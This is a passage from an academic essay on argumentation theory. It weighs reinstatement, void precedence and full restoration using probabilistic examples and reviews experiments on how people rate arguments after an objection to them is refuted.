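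Supporters can also explain why the car pitch works: the durability of diesel engines is a reason to buy the car whether or not anyone mentions the price, so a₅ supports a₁ as well as answering a₄. Bonzon and colleagues concede that void precedence, which ranks an argument with no attackers above any attacked one, should hold if a framework contains all the relevant information. They reject it only for debates in which further arguments may still appear.

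This reply works well for procatalepsis but less well for critical questions. A witness who passes a searching test is more likely to be reliable, which makes a premise more plausible, and the plausibility of premises is one of Amgoud's own three factors. One could record the test result as a separate argument in the witness's favour. But then void precedence can hold only between arguments that are otherwise alike, because a witness who has passed the test may be more credible than one nobody has questioned.

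Most of the remaining conflict disappears once each side specifies which kind of strength it means. No single ranking can satisfy both void precedence and the procatalepsis principle, but a person can use one ranking for contextual strength and another for persuasiveness. Prakken criticises Bonzon and colleagues for combining persuasion with older principles in a single measure.

Void precedence and full restoration still conflict on contextual strength, since void precedence ranks A below C and full restoration ranks them equal. Prakken's model cannot settle this conflict, because it compares contextual status, which he takes from Dung, before it counts attack points. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's burden ranking compares numbers of attackers first, so it ranks A below C, as void precedence requires. Prakken rejects that ranking because it can place an argument with two refuted objections below an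 argument with one unanswered objection. That is a serious fault, but Matt and Toni's method shows that a ranking can avoid it and still satisfy void precedence.

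## Whether doubt remains after an objection is refuted

The dispute between full restoration and void precedence is easier to examine with probabilities, because we can compare a conclusion's probability before the objection, after it, and after the reply.

### A rumour about a ferry

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a ferry will sail tomorrow:

- A: The ferry will sail, because it is on the timetable.
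- B: The timetable is no guide tomorrow, because the crew will be on strike.
- C: Some reply to B.

To use invented numbers, let the ferry have a 90 per cent chance of sailing if there is no strike, and a 10 per cent chance if there is one, since managers sometimes crew it themselves. If b is the probability of a strike, then:

probability that the ferry sails = 0.9 × (1 − b) + 0.1 × b = 0.9 − 0.8b

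Crews do strike now and then, so the traveller starts with b at 10 per cent. Another passenger then says that the crew will strike, which raises b to 80 per cent. The final result depends on the reply:

| What the traveller has heard | Strike | Ferry sails |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about a strike | 10% | 82% |
| the passenger's claim | 80% | 26% |
| the claim, and that the passenger only half heard the news | 30% | 66% |
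| the claim, and that the passenger was reading last year's newspaper | 10% | 82% |
| the claim, and that the crew has just signed an agreement not to strike | 0% | 90% |

So a refuted objection can leave an argument weaker, as strong as before, or stronger. A is weaker if a strike is still more likely than it was before anyone mentioned one, and stronger if a strike is now less likely. This assumes that the claim and the reply affect the ferry's chances only by changing the chance of a strike.

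How far A recovers also depends on the kind of reply. The passenger's claim moves the odds of a strike from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1, so the traveller must think the claim 36 times as likely if there is a strike as if there isn't. The old newspaper undercuts the claim completely, because it shows that the passenger would have said the same thing either way, and the odds go back to 1 to 9. Undercutting normally can't push them any lower, because it only removes the evidence for a strike. (A habitual liar would be an exception.) The signed agreement rebuts the claim by giving evidence that there will be no strike, so it can push the odds below 1 to 9. If a second passenger, exactly as reliable as the first, says that there will be no strike, the two claims cancel out and A returns to 82 per cent. A less reliable passenger would leave it lower.

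Full restoration is therefore exactly right when C completely undercuts B, as the blizzard was supposed to undercut the penguin sighting. Otherwise, it is right only when the evidence happens to balance.

If 90 per cent was A's real strength all along, a refutation can do no more than restore it. Some formal models work this way. *smProbLog* (2023) gives each argument a prior belief that is independent of the other arguments, and attacks can only lower it. If an attack is an independent cause of rejection, a prior of 90 per cent and an attack that succeeds eight times in nine reproduce every figure in the table. But then B is already weakly attacking A before anyone has spoken. The h-categoriser also gives an argument full strength when nobody has objected to it, as if every unspoken objection were false. A traveller who has heard nothing about a strike should not be certain that there won't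 be one, so 82 per cent is the fairer starting point. Lumer's *Strength of Justification* equates a justification's strength with the degree to which it excludes possible errors. On that view, the signed agreement improves the traveller's justification because it excludes one way she could have been wrong.

### Partial defeat

Epistemologists distinguish complete defeaters, which leave a belief wholly unjustified, from partial ones, which only make it less justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a man who hears pattering at the window, sees drops on the glass and concludes that it is raining. His wife tells him that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose, but she has the look she gets when she is trying to fool him. He should probably be less sure that it is raining, but still believe it.

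The refutation here is also incomplete. The wife's look undercuts what she says, but some doubt about the rain remains because she might be telling the truth. Some doubt would also remain if the passenger had only half heard the news about the strike.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, based his account of partial defeat on some unusual lotteries. In one, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and nine other tickets have about an 11 per cent chance each. In another, ticket 1 has the same chance, but there are 9,999 other tickets with about a one-in-10,000 chance each. (Pollock gives 0.000011 for these tickets, which must be a slip, since their chances would add up to only 11 per cent.) One can argue that ticket 1 will win because each of the others will lose. This argument is much stronger in the large lottery, where every other ticket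 is almost certain to lose. Pollock concludes that we are less justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose in the large lottery, although the argument that it will win is still too weak to defeat that belief.

But ticket 1 is equally likely to lose in both lotteries, so anyone who measures justification by probability will deny that there is a difference to explain. The man at the window is a better example of partial defeat, because the probability of rain does fall.

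### What an objection reveals besides its content

So far, the passenger's claim has mattered only as evidence of a strike, but it could tell the traveller other things as well.

A refuted objection could still be a sign of other objections that nobody has stated. Perhaps people spread rumours of strikes mainly when a crew and its employer are quarrelling, and a discontented crew may refuse to work overtime. Suppose this possibility lowers the ferry's chance of sailing if there is no strike from 90 to 75 per cent. Even after the signed agreement rules out a strike and reduces B's probability to zero, A's probability is 75 per cent, below the original 82.

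The reply that defeats B could also weaken A by showing that both came from the same bad source. If the same passenger had told the traveller about the timetable, and was reading last year's newspaper, the timetable may be out of date too.

Finally, an objection may reveal that the topic is in dispute. *'Partial defeaters' and the epistemology of disagreement* argues that disagreement with someone equally well placed can remove some, but not all, of a belief's justification. Suppose a port official, who knows as much about ferries as the traveller does, expects the ferry to stay in harbour and mentions the strike. The traveller proves that there is no strike, but the official still expects it to stay in harbour. That expectation is a reason for doubt, though not necessarily a decisive one, even if the official's only stated argument was bad. Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*,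 points out that learning of a disagreement is a reason to be less confident, but that something else may defeat this reason. The traveller might learn, for example, that the official makes the same prediction every week.

Defenders of full restoration have a natural reply to all these cases: the remaining doubt comes from a new argument. In the case of the quarrelling crew, the new argument is:

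- D: The ferry may not sail, because the crew and the company are in dispute.

C does not defeat D, so the reinstatement principle does not apply, as in Prakken's treatment of Beth's case. In the case of the bad source, C attacks both A and B. Disagreement can also be an argument. Knoks's *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation* uses abstract argumentation to model the view that people should become less confident when their equals disagree with them.

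We can test whether this is more than relabelling by keeping B and its refutation but removing the rumour. Suppose a second traveller thinks of a strike by herself, telephones the union and learns about the agreement. She has considered the same objection and found the same answer, but she has no evidence of a quarrel, so she should be 90 per cent confident. The traveller who heard the rumour should be only 75 per cent confident, because nobody has refuted the fact that a passenger said there would be a strike. Similarly, someone who learns that Tom Grabit's mother is a liar can still believe that she said Tom was away.

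The traveller might say that the ferry will probably sail, though she is less sure than she was. Dung's theory cannot represent "less sure", so the defenders' reply is harder to sustain than it looks. If D defeats A, the grounded extension is {C, D} and the traveller must stop accepting A, although the ferry is still 75 per cent likely to sail. If D is too weak to defeat A, the arrow from D to A is removed and A has the same status as an argument that was never attacked. To say that D weakens A slightly, the defenders need degrees of strength.

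When arguments are accepted by degrees, the two sides often agree that A ends up weaker, but they disagree about what could remedy this. If the doubt comes from D, the traveller can remove it by finding out whether the crew will work overtime. Under void precedence, A ranks below every unattacked argument whatever she finds out. The defenders' account is more believable here.

It also explains why a fixed penalty for each refuted objection can't be right. Ten refuted objections may suggest that an eleventh exists if they came from independent experts, but if they came from an organised campaign, they may suggest only that someone is paying for objections. Pollock makes a similar point about testimony. Two witnesses who agree are usually better evidence than one, but not in a community where people confirm each other's statements only when they are lying.

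### Objections that nobody has raised

An argument that seems to have no attackers may have some that the reasoner hasn't come across. In a case by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She does not know that the leader's supporters have falsely claimed on national television that the bullet killed someone else. Harman thinks this denial keeps Jill from knowing that the leader is dead, even though she missed it.

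In an extended version of the case, Kate reads the same report, watches the broadcast and then learns that the supporters were lying. Kate's argument has a refuted attacker, while Jill's has no attackers. If Harman is right about Jill, Kate is in the better position because she can know that the leader is dead and Jill can't. Not everyone accepts Harman's verdict, but it at least challenges the idea that an argument is always better off without attackers.

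The "constellations" approach to probabilistic argumentation represents this kind of uncertainty by giving each argument and attack a probability of belonging in the framework. In *Graduality in Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Spaans and Doder calculate an argument's strength in every framework that might be the right one, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of its framework.

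One of their examples compares two arguments under the h-categoriser. The first, a, has a possible attacker x, which nothing attacks. The second, b, has a definite attacker, which another argument refutes. So b has a strength of 2/3, while a has 1 if x is absent and 1/2 if it is present. If p is the probability of x, the expected strength of a is 1 − p/2:

| Probability of an unanswered objection to a | Expected strength of a | Strength of b |
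|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 0.55 | 2/3 |

Spaans and Doder use the example to show that equally strong attackers need not do equal damage. The example also shows that an argument with a refuted objection can be stronger than an unexamined one, even under a rule that penalises arguments for every refuted objection. Once p exceeds 2/3, b is stronger than a. This comparison assumes that b faces no further objections. If both arguments were equally exposed to a new attack, a would remain stronger.

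### Believing an argument and believing its conclusion

In the ferry example, the probabilities belong to statements, such as "the ferry will sail". Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, give them to arguments instead. They interpret P(A) as the degree to which someone believes that A's premises and the derivation of its claim are both valid. Two of their conditions matter most for reinstatement:

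- Coherence: if B attacks A, then P(A) is at most 1 − P(B).
- Optimism: P(A) is at least 1 minus the sum of its attackers' probabilities.

Optimism gives an unattacked argument a probability of 1, because there are no attackers' probabilities to subtract. In the three-argument chain, C therefore has probability 1, B has 0 and A has 1, so A recovers fully. Hunter and Thimm also consider audiences who doubt unattacked arguments. If optimism applies only to attacked arguments, the two conditions give P(B) = 1 − P(C) and P(A) = P(C). An audience that is 70 per cent convinced by C must then be 70 per cent convinced by A, however good or bad A's premises are. That seems wrong, because a sound reply to one objection can't make up for a poor premise.

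Probability theory alone does not supply the reinstatement rule. Hunter and Thimm state that coherence, certainty about unattacked arguments and a restriction to the values 0, 0.5 and 1 together give exactly Dung's complete extensions, but the chain is a counterexample. With C at 1, B at 0 and A at 0.5, all these conditions hold, yet A is undecided even though its only attacker is rejected. The cautious reasoner who accepts the blizzard and takes no view on Tweety holds this position. Adding optimism as a further assumption rules it out, but on the chain optimism amounts to reinstatement.

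The ferry example itself violates coherence. When a strike is 80 per cent likely, coherence caps A at 20 per cent, but the ferry has a 26 per cent chance of sailing. The extra 6 points come from the chance that managers will crew the ferry during a strike. If they do, A's conclusion is true even though the timetable was no guide to whether the ferry would sail. Prakken (2018) makes a related complaint in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, that the probability of an argument is unclear because an argument is generally "neither a statement nor an event".

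Because of this difference, a rise in the conclusion's probability doesn't show that the original argument has recovered. If the traveller learns that managers will definitely crew the ferry during the strike, she should again be confident that it will sail, but the argument from the timetable has not recovered. Horty made the same point about the magic penguin, which flies, but not because it is a bird.

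Prakken proposes measuring an argument's internal strength by the probability that its premises, intermediate conclusions and final conclusion are all true. An argument's strength then depends on how it reaches its conclusion. For example, "Bart is Dutch, so he probably cycles, so he is probably healthy" can differ in strength from "Bart is Dutch, so he probably swims, so he is probably healthy", although both have the same premise and final conclusion.

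Calculating this strength usually requires assuming that each step depends only on the step before it, and conflicting arguments may make incompatible assumptions. For example, most people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but most English-speaking university employees there do not. Someone who applies the first generalization to such an employee assumes that the job makes no difference, which the second contradicts. Prakken concludes in *On Relating Abstract and Structured Probabilistic Argumentation* that one cannot calculate an argument's probabilistic strength without considering its attackers. The ferry example avoided this problem only because it stipulated how likely the ferry was to sail with and without a strike, and such figures are rarely available for real arguments.

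Probabilities also have trouble recording which argument attacks which. *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013) finds an odd symmetry in Pollock's definition of defeat: if D and E are both reasons to believe H, then D defeats E's support for H exactly when E defeats D's. Comparing probabilities doesn't remove the symmetry. Suppose evidence supports H to the extent that it raises H's probability. Then D weakens E's support for H when:

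P(H given D and E) − P(H given D) < P(H given E) − P(H)

Swapping two of the terms gives:

P(H given D and E) − P(H given E) < P(H given D) − P(H)

The inequality for D to weaken E's support for H is equivalent to the inequality for E to weaken D's support for H. Let E be an object's red appearance, D the red light shining on it, and H the claim that the object is red. The light undercuts the appearance, but nobody would say that the appearance undercuts the light. An argumentation framework can represent this difference by including an attack from the light on the appearance and none in the other direction.

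Pollock objected more broadly to treating justification as probability. If an engineer uses 100 independent measurements, each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent, yet engineers calculate the size of girders this way. Pollock therefore held that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise. Verheij replies in *Arguments and Their Strength* that standard probability theory can accommodate Pollock's reasons and defeaters as well as argument strength. The engineer example is also unconvincing because a girder with a safety margin can hold even if a few of the measurements are slightly wrong.

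## How people judge arguments whose attackers are refuted

Since 2010, researchers have tested reinstatement on human readers. In the experiments that measured readers' confidence in an argument before an objection and after its refutation, confidence ended below its starting level, as it would if a refuted objection still weakened its target. If people reasoned as full restoration recommends, their confidence would return to its starting level, and if surviving an objection strengthened an argument, their confidence would end up higher.

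### Alex's car

Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six short sets of arguments, first with A alone, then with B added, then with C added as well. One set was about a car:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's car got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

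Readers rated A's conclusion on a scale from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true"), where 4 meant "as false as true".

| What readers had seen | Average confidence in A's conclusion |
|---|---|
| A | 5.9 |
| A and B | 4.0 |
| A, B and C | 5.2 |

All three differences were statistically significant. B cost A 1.9 points and C gave back 1.2 of them, or 63 per cent.

If ratings rise linearly with argument strength, we can compare the 63 per cent recovery with the formulas. Under the h-categoriser, C restores only a third of the loss. Under DF-QuAD, C restores a fraction equal to its own base score, so we would expect a recovery of 63 per cent if C were a decent but imperfect reply. DF-QuAD also restores A completely when C is perfect, so we can conclude little from the shortfall until we know how good a refutation C was.

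Rahwan and colleagues checked this by asking 18 other people to rate B's conclusion, first with B alone and then with C added. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.1, so these readers still thought Alex's battery was about as likely as not to be working. They were far from rejecting B's conclusion, which contradicts A's premise. Anyone who thinks the battery has even odds of working has good reason to be less sure that the car will halt.

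The check is hard to interpret, however, because these 18 people never saw A. With no other information about the battery, someone who thought B completely worthless should also have ended up near the midpoint. Asking whether they still believed B's premise, that the car had a new battery, would have been more useful. Many of them probably did to some extent, since people can change a car battery at home when the garage is closed. In another set, B is that Mary limits her phone use because she has a speech disorder, and C is that she has no speech disorder because she is a singer. This set has a similar weakness, because some people who stammer sing well.

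In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues compared simple with floating reinstatement by giving four new sets of arguments to 47 people in two groups. The simple group saw a single reply to B, and the floating group saw two replies that contradicted each other, such as that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. In both groups, confidence fell after B and then recovered only partly. The amount of recovery did not differ detectably between the groups, and a reader's preference for one of the two replies did not seem to matter.

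Rahwan and colleagues concluded that preferred semantics, which accepts A in the floating case, describes people's judgments better than grounded semantics, which does not. But the experiment had fewer than 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants also knew that neither rabbits nor cats fly, so both replies gave them a new reason to believe A's premise that Cody does not fly.

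### A larger replication

The result from the 20 people in Dubai held up in a larger sample. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues recruited 390 volunteers for three online experiments, 130 for each. They reused the six original sets of arguments and added two of their own, and each volunteer rated four sets. After the researchers removed incomplete answers, 103, 96 and 110 people remained.

The first experiment repeated the original procedure. Average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.61 when readers saw A alone and 5.21 after they had also seen B and C. This gap of 0.4 points is smaller than the original 0.7, but with so many more readers it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

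The other two experiments tested explanations of the gap. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that people in reasoning experiments suspend their disbelief. A reader can think of many reasons why a car with a dead battery might not halt, but ignores them for the sake of the task until the experimenter raises an objection. The reader then starts to consider the others too. In 2018, Prakken and de Winter proposed a variation in which hearing one objection makes others seem more likely.

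If either suggestion is right, the gap isn't evidence of residual weakening. A's first rating would have been too high because readers were ignoring objections they already knew about, just as a traveller is too confident about the ferry if they forget that crews sometimes strike. The lower rating would reflect objections that nobody has refuted.

In the second experiment, readers saw A, B and C together and gave one rating. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues expected these readers to suspend disbelief about the whole story and therefore rate A's conclusion higher than people who had met the arguments one at a time. The average rating was 5.12, which did not differ significantly from the other group's 5.21.

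This is only weak evidence against suspended disbelief. A reader who sees all three arguments at once still sees an objection, which could prompt doubts about the rest of the story. This version may also have been harder, since a higher proportion of people gave up on it (26 per cent, against 21 and 15 per cent for the others). Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people who find a task difficult may move towards a neutral answer, which could have hidden a small improvement.

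The result is more informative about whether readers' earlier ratings kept their final ones low. In the original procedure, readers rated A's conclusion after B and again after C, so they might have stayed close to the low number they gave after B. Readers in the second experiment had given no earlier rating, yet they were no more confident in the conclusion.

In the third experiment, readers saw the general rules behind each story before meeting A, B and C one at a time. For the car, the rules were that a car halts if its battery does not work, that a battery works if it was new that day, and that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. These readers were more confident than those in the first experiment, both at the start and at the end, and the gap between the two ratings was about as large as before. Prakken and de Winter's suggestion implies that they should have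 been less confident at the start, because they already knew what might go wrong, and more confident at the end, because B no longer came as a surprise.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that the rules reassured people. A simpler possibility is that the rules made the arguments better. "The battery is not working, so the car will halt" is more convincing to someone who has just read that cars halt when their batteries fail.

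The third experiment is the hardest of the three to explain with full restoration. The rules removed the most obvious fault in C, because a reader who accepted them could no longer suppose that Alex had changed the battery at home. This made C a much better refutation, but the gap remained. The gap can be explained without residual weakening, but that requires a closer look at whether C attacks B or each attacks the other.

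### Attacks that readers take to be mutual

One of the sets that Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues added is about a power cut:

- A: There is a power cut, so Claire cannot charge her phone.
- B: The TV is on, so there is no power cut.
- C: The TV is broken, so it cannot be on.

The experimenters meant C to defeat B. But if the TV is on, it can't be badly broken, so B's premise is just as good a reason to reject C. Nothing in the story indicates which statement is true. The car example has the same problem once readers know the general rules. If nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed, then a new battery shows that the garage was open.

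When B and C attack each other, Dung's theory no longer requires a reasoner to accept A. A reader who took the attacks to be mutual could rate A's conclusion at 5.2 instead of 5.9 without rejecting full restoration, because on that reading C has not refuted B.

In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume tested how people read such conflicts. They showed 27 students pairs of arguments and asked them to accept, reject or stay undecided about each argument. A student who rejected A and accepted B evidently thought that B attacked A but not the reverse, while a student who was undecided about both evidently thought that they attacked each other. Fourteen researchers in formal argumentation saw larger sets of arguments and marked directly which arguments attacked which.

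| How B conflicts with A | Students: one-way | Students: mutual | Experts: one-way | Experts: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradicts a premise of A | 16% | 69% | 42% | 52% |
| gives newer research for the opposite conclusion | 56% | 38% | 36% | 57% |
| gives more specific information for the opposite conclusion | 65% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| denies that A's source is trustworthy | 77% | 4% | 65% | under 1% |
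| denies a generalisation that A relies on | 81% | 4% | 86% | 14% |

The "one-way" columns count only attacks from B to A, the direction the designers intended. Every supposedly one-way attack in the Dubai experiments was of the kind in the first row. For the pairs from those experiments, only 17 per cent of the students' answers and 44 per cent of the experts' matched the intended direction.

Most readers of those stories therefore probably did not have the three-argument chain in mind. This is the most serious problem with using the experiments as evidence about reinstatement. A better test might use attacks on a source's reliability, such as the blizzard reply, because readers mostly treat these attacks as one-way.

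Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2015 study by Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus, who modelled everyday discussions with supporting as well as attacking arguments. Participants did not evaluate the arguments as the formal theory requires, including in cases of reinstatement. Leila Amgoud has cited the result in favour of the principle that fewer attackers are better. In one discussion, one person says that the family should buy an SUV because it is the right choice, and another answers that they cannot afford it. Rosenfeld and Kraus drew a single arrow from the second argument to the first. Some participants may instead have seen a disagreement in which neither argument defeats the other.

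The order of the arguments could matter too. Both sets of experiments always presented A first, then B, then C. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to believe what they hear earlier, which would help B resist C. But A came before B, so the same tendency should have helped A resist B. None of these experiments changed the order, which would be an easy way to test whether it matters.

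### Accepting A again

Cramer and Guillaume then ran an experiment, reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, with sets of arguments whose direction of attack they had already checked. In that check, students' answers matched the intended attacks in 77 per cent of cases and experts' in 87 per cent. The 130 participants were students at the University of Luxembourg, and 45 of them saw the simple chain. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed these verdicts in a small group, and then gave a final verdict alone.

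After the discussion, most students accepted A and C and rejected B, as every semantics that Cramer and Guillaume compared requires. Acceptance of A was lowest in a set of arguments based on news reports, in which A's main claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Of the 15 students who saw this set, six accepted A, six rejected it and three were undecided. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some of them found the claim implausible.

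Sixty other students saw a floating version. They too mostly accepted A and rejected B, but were undecided about the two rival replies. The other 25 saw a set in which three replies to B attacked one another in a ring. On this set, CF2 predicted 56 per cent of the final verdicts on A and B, preferred and grounded semantics predicted 12 per cent, and the remaining 32 per cent fitted none of them. But this comparison comes from a single set of arguments.

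*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a fuller report on the same students, is less encouraging for reinstatement. It also gives their verdicts from before the discussion. Accepting A was the most common verdict in the simple chain, but the differences between accepting, rejecting and being undecided were small enough that chance could explain them.

Discussion may have helped the students think more clearly. They also drew arrows between the arguments, and for the simple chain the proportion of correct answers about the arrows rose from 83 to 89 per cent after discussion. But the students were instructed to reach a consensus in their groups if they could, and were told that there was one correct answer, so some may have gone along with the others, as Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge. The 45 students also formed only 15 groups, so their final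 verdicts are not 45 independent pieces of evidence.

The instructions also favored A by telling students to accept an argument by default unless the other arguments gave a reason to reject it. A student who has rejected B and follows this instruction will accept A. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply the reinstatement rule when given most of it, but not that they reason this way by themselves.

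One set also failed to separate reinstatement from ordinary support:

- A: A 1972 encyclopaedia classes amylase as an enzyme, so a specimen of pure amylase consists of an enzyme.
- B: A 2006 article found that amylase is not an enzyme, so the specimen does not consist of one.
- C: A 2011 study corrected mistakes in that article and found that amylase is an active enzyme.

C defeats B, but it also gives a new and better reason to believe A's conclusion. A student who ignored the encyclopaedia would still have thought that the specimen consisted of an enzyme. Horty's magic penguin example has the same problem. In the floating version, one 2011 study finds that amylase is an active enzyme and another finds that it is an inactive one. Every final verdict on A and B in that version matched preferred semantics, which is not surprising because the two newest studies both found that amylase is an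 enzyme.

Guillaume and colleagues compared how well two sets of arrows predicted students' final verdicts. Under CF2, the arrows the experimenters intended predicted 72 per cent of the verdicts, and the arrows each student drew predicted 64 per cent. If readers work out their verdicts from the attacks they see, the students' own arrows should have predicted better. So a reader who sees B and C as attacking each other may not draw the conclusion about A that follows in formal theory. The explanation from mutual attacks still gives good reason to doubt what the earlier experiments measured, but nobody has yet shown that such attacks caused the gap.

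*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, reports an earlier experiment in which people's verdicts also matched the formal theory in most cases. These findings concern only whether acceptance is restored. The Luxembourg experiment offered three possible answers, so a student who accepted A a little less firmly than before would still tick "accept", and the experiment could not have detected residual weakening. The Dubai experiments could detect it, but most readers probably saw the arguments in them as attacking each other. A good test would combine the Dubai scale with arguments like those in Luxembourg, leaving out any in which C supports A.

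### Ratings of strength

The largest experiment had the worst result for reinstatement. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people in Britain and the United States through an online panel. Each saw one set of three arguments, all at once, and rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5. One set was about the weather:

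- A: It will not rain today.
- B: It will rain, because there are clouds.
- C: These are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain.

The other set was about whether it matters if people drink natural or laboratory-made water, and was meant to provoke a bias in favour of natural things. Some participants also saw a diagram of the attacks.

Petrović and colleagues counted a participant as complying with reinstatement if they rated A above B, and C at least as high as A. This includes both full restoration, where A and C are rated equally, and void precedence, where C is rated higher. Only 10.3 to 16.5 per cent of participants complied, depending on the group. Someone who picked three ratings at random would comply 16 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 125 possible combinations meet the condition. Neither the diagram nor the topic made a significant difference.

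In the weather set without a diagram, participants gave A an average rating of 2.3, B 3.2 and C 4.1. They rated B, the refuted objection, as stronger than A, the argument it had failed to defeat. Petrović and colleagues point out that A ("It will not rain today") is a bare assertion, while B and C both give a reason. People who rate A as a weak argument are judging it correctly. In Prakken's terms, the participants may have been rating inferential strength, which a refutation should not change.

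The experiment also had no rating of A before B appeared, so we can't tell whether A recovered. B may have started at 4 and fallen to 3.2, and A may have ended as strong as it began. Low compliance could occur in this design whether A recovered fully, stayed weaker or became stronger than it was at first.

Participants did much better on void precedence, which here means rating C above both A and B. Between 44 and 70 per cent complied, compared with 24 per cent for random ratings. But C was also the only argument backed by specialised knowledge, so we can't tell whether people rated it highly because it had no attackers. Compliance was lower for the water set, mainly because people rated its C lower, at 3.7 without a diagram against 4.1 for the weather set. Nothing attacks C in either set, so the difference must come from the content.

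An earlier experiment by Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, reported in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, found more benefit from diagrams. It tested 96 people on void precedence and three other principles, and those who saw diagrams followed the principles more often. They had also worked through a tutorial and several exercises first, which Petrović and colleagues think may explain the different result.

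*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, reports two studies that give some support to this idea. In the first, diagrams improved compliance with the same four principles, particularly among people who tend to check their first intuitions. The second study added two principles, including simple reinstatement. Diagrams again helped with the earlier principles, but not with the new ones. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and drawing a diagram helped participants who weren't given one. Participants still had trouble with simple reinstatement, and the article concludes that their intuition about defence "diverges significantly from that of the researchers".

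This conclusion may be right, but the weather set is a reason for caution about where people diverge from Dung. People who rate an unsupported claim low may share Dung's idea of defence but mean something different by "strong". In the Dubai experiments, participants rated how likely A's conclusion was to be true, and a reply to B did raise A's rating. Experimenters studying defence would do better to ask about belief, or to give A a supporting reason.

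### Retracted information

Psychologists had studied a similar failure to recover long before anyone tested reinstatement. In the continued influence effect, people go on using information after it has been withdrawn. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert described a well-known demonstration in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, many still blamed the paint and gas, including people who remembered the correction. The effect was smaller when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

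Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had found something similar in people's beliefs about themselves, in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and were told that they had done well or badly. The experimenter then revealed that the scores were made up. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

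In the second experiment, the refutation was about as complete as it could be, because the score was the only evidence about each person's ability and the person who supplied it explained that it was made up. Suppose a participant thought she was fairly perceptive (A), heard that she had done badly (B), and then learned that the score was invented (C). If she still thinks less of her ability than she did before the test, her confidence in A has failed to recover, as readers' confidence did in the Dubai example. But hardly anyone would call an invented score a reason to think less of oneself, and psychologists generally treat the effect as a mistake.

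A common explanation is that people start to explain the score as soon as they hear it. Someone who hears that she did badly may remember other occasions when she misjudged people, and the experimenter's confession doesn't refute those memories. On this account, something that nobody has refuted remains after C, as in the cases of Beth and the discontented ferry crew. But Beth really is a new employee, and that bears on her wealth, whereas the participant searched her memory for failures only because she had heard a fictitious score. Her memories may be accurate, but they are a biased sample, because she could have found as many successes if the score had been high.

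The comparison suggests two accounts of the gap in the Dubai experiments. If readers fully accepted that Alex's car did not get a new battery, but the mere mention of one still made them less confident that the car would halt, they made the same kind of mistake as the participants who kept blaming the paint. If they doubted C, or saw B and C as contradictory and had no way to decide between them, their lower confidence was reasonable. Because the ratings of A's conclusion fit both accounts, an experimenter would have to ask the same readers how far they still believed B's premise, then check whether those who had completely given it up were as confident in A as at the start.

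Neither account supports residual weakening as a rule for good reasoning. On the first, the gap is an error, and on the second, it is reasonable because B has not been fully defeated, so full restoration does not apply.

### From how people reason to how they should

Even if the better experiment still found a gap, the result would support a narrower claim than the general principle of void precedence. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues observe that these experiments compare an argument with itself, before and after an attack. Void precedence also ranks every unattacked argument above every attacked one, including arguments on different subjects, and neither the Dubai nor the online experiments compared two different arguments in this way.

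There is a reasonable case for taking such findings seriously because, as Rahwan and colleagues point out, theorists already rely on intuitions about examples. When Horty argued against accepting A in floating cases, he reported that most people he had asked were suspicious of it, but admitted, "I have not done a formal survey". If a theorist's own reaction to the Tweety example counts as evidence, the reactions of a few hundred other people presumably count too. Pollock went further and held that human reasoning follows rules that people have internalised. On that view, experiments on how people reason could help to discover those rules.

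People also make systematic mistakes. They are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, as Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note, but few conclude that probability theory is wrong. The continued influence effect is more directly relevant, because a theory built to match what people do would have to let an invented score count against a person's ability even after everyone has agreed that it was invented.

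In a task devised by Peter Wason, people have to work out how to check whether a rule of the form "if p then q" is true, and most adults get it wrong. As Guillaume and colleagues describe the debate, many researchers concluded that human reasoning is irrational, but one could also conclude that classical logic describes it poorly, and people's answers alone can't settle which is right.

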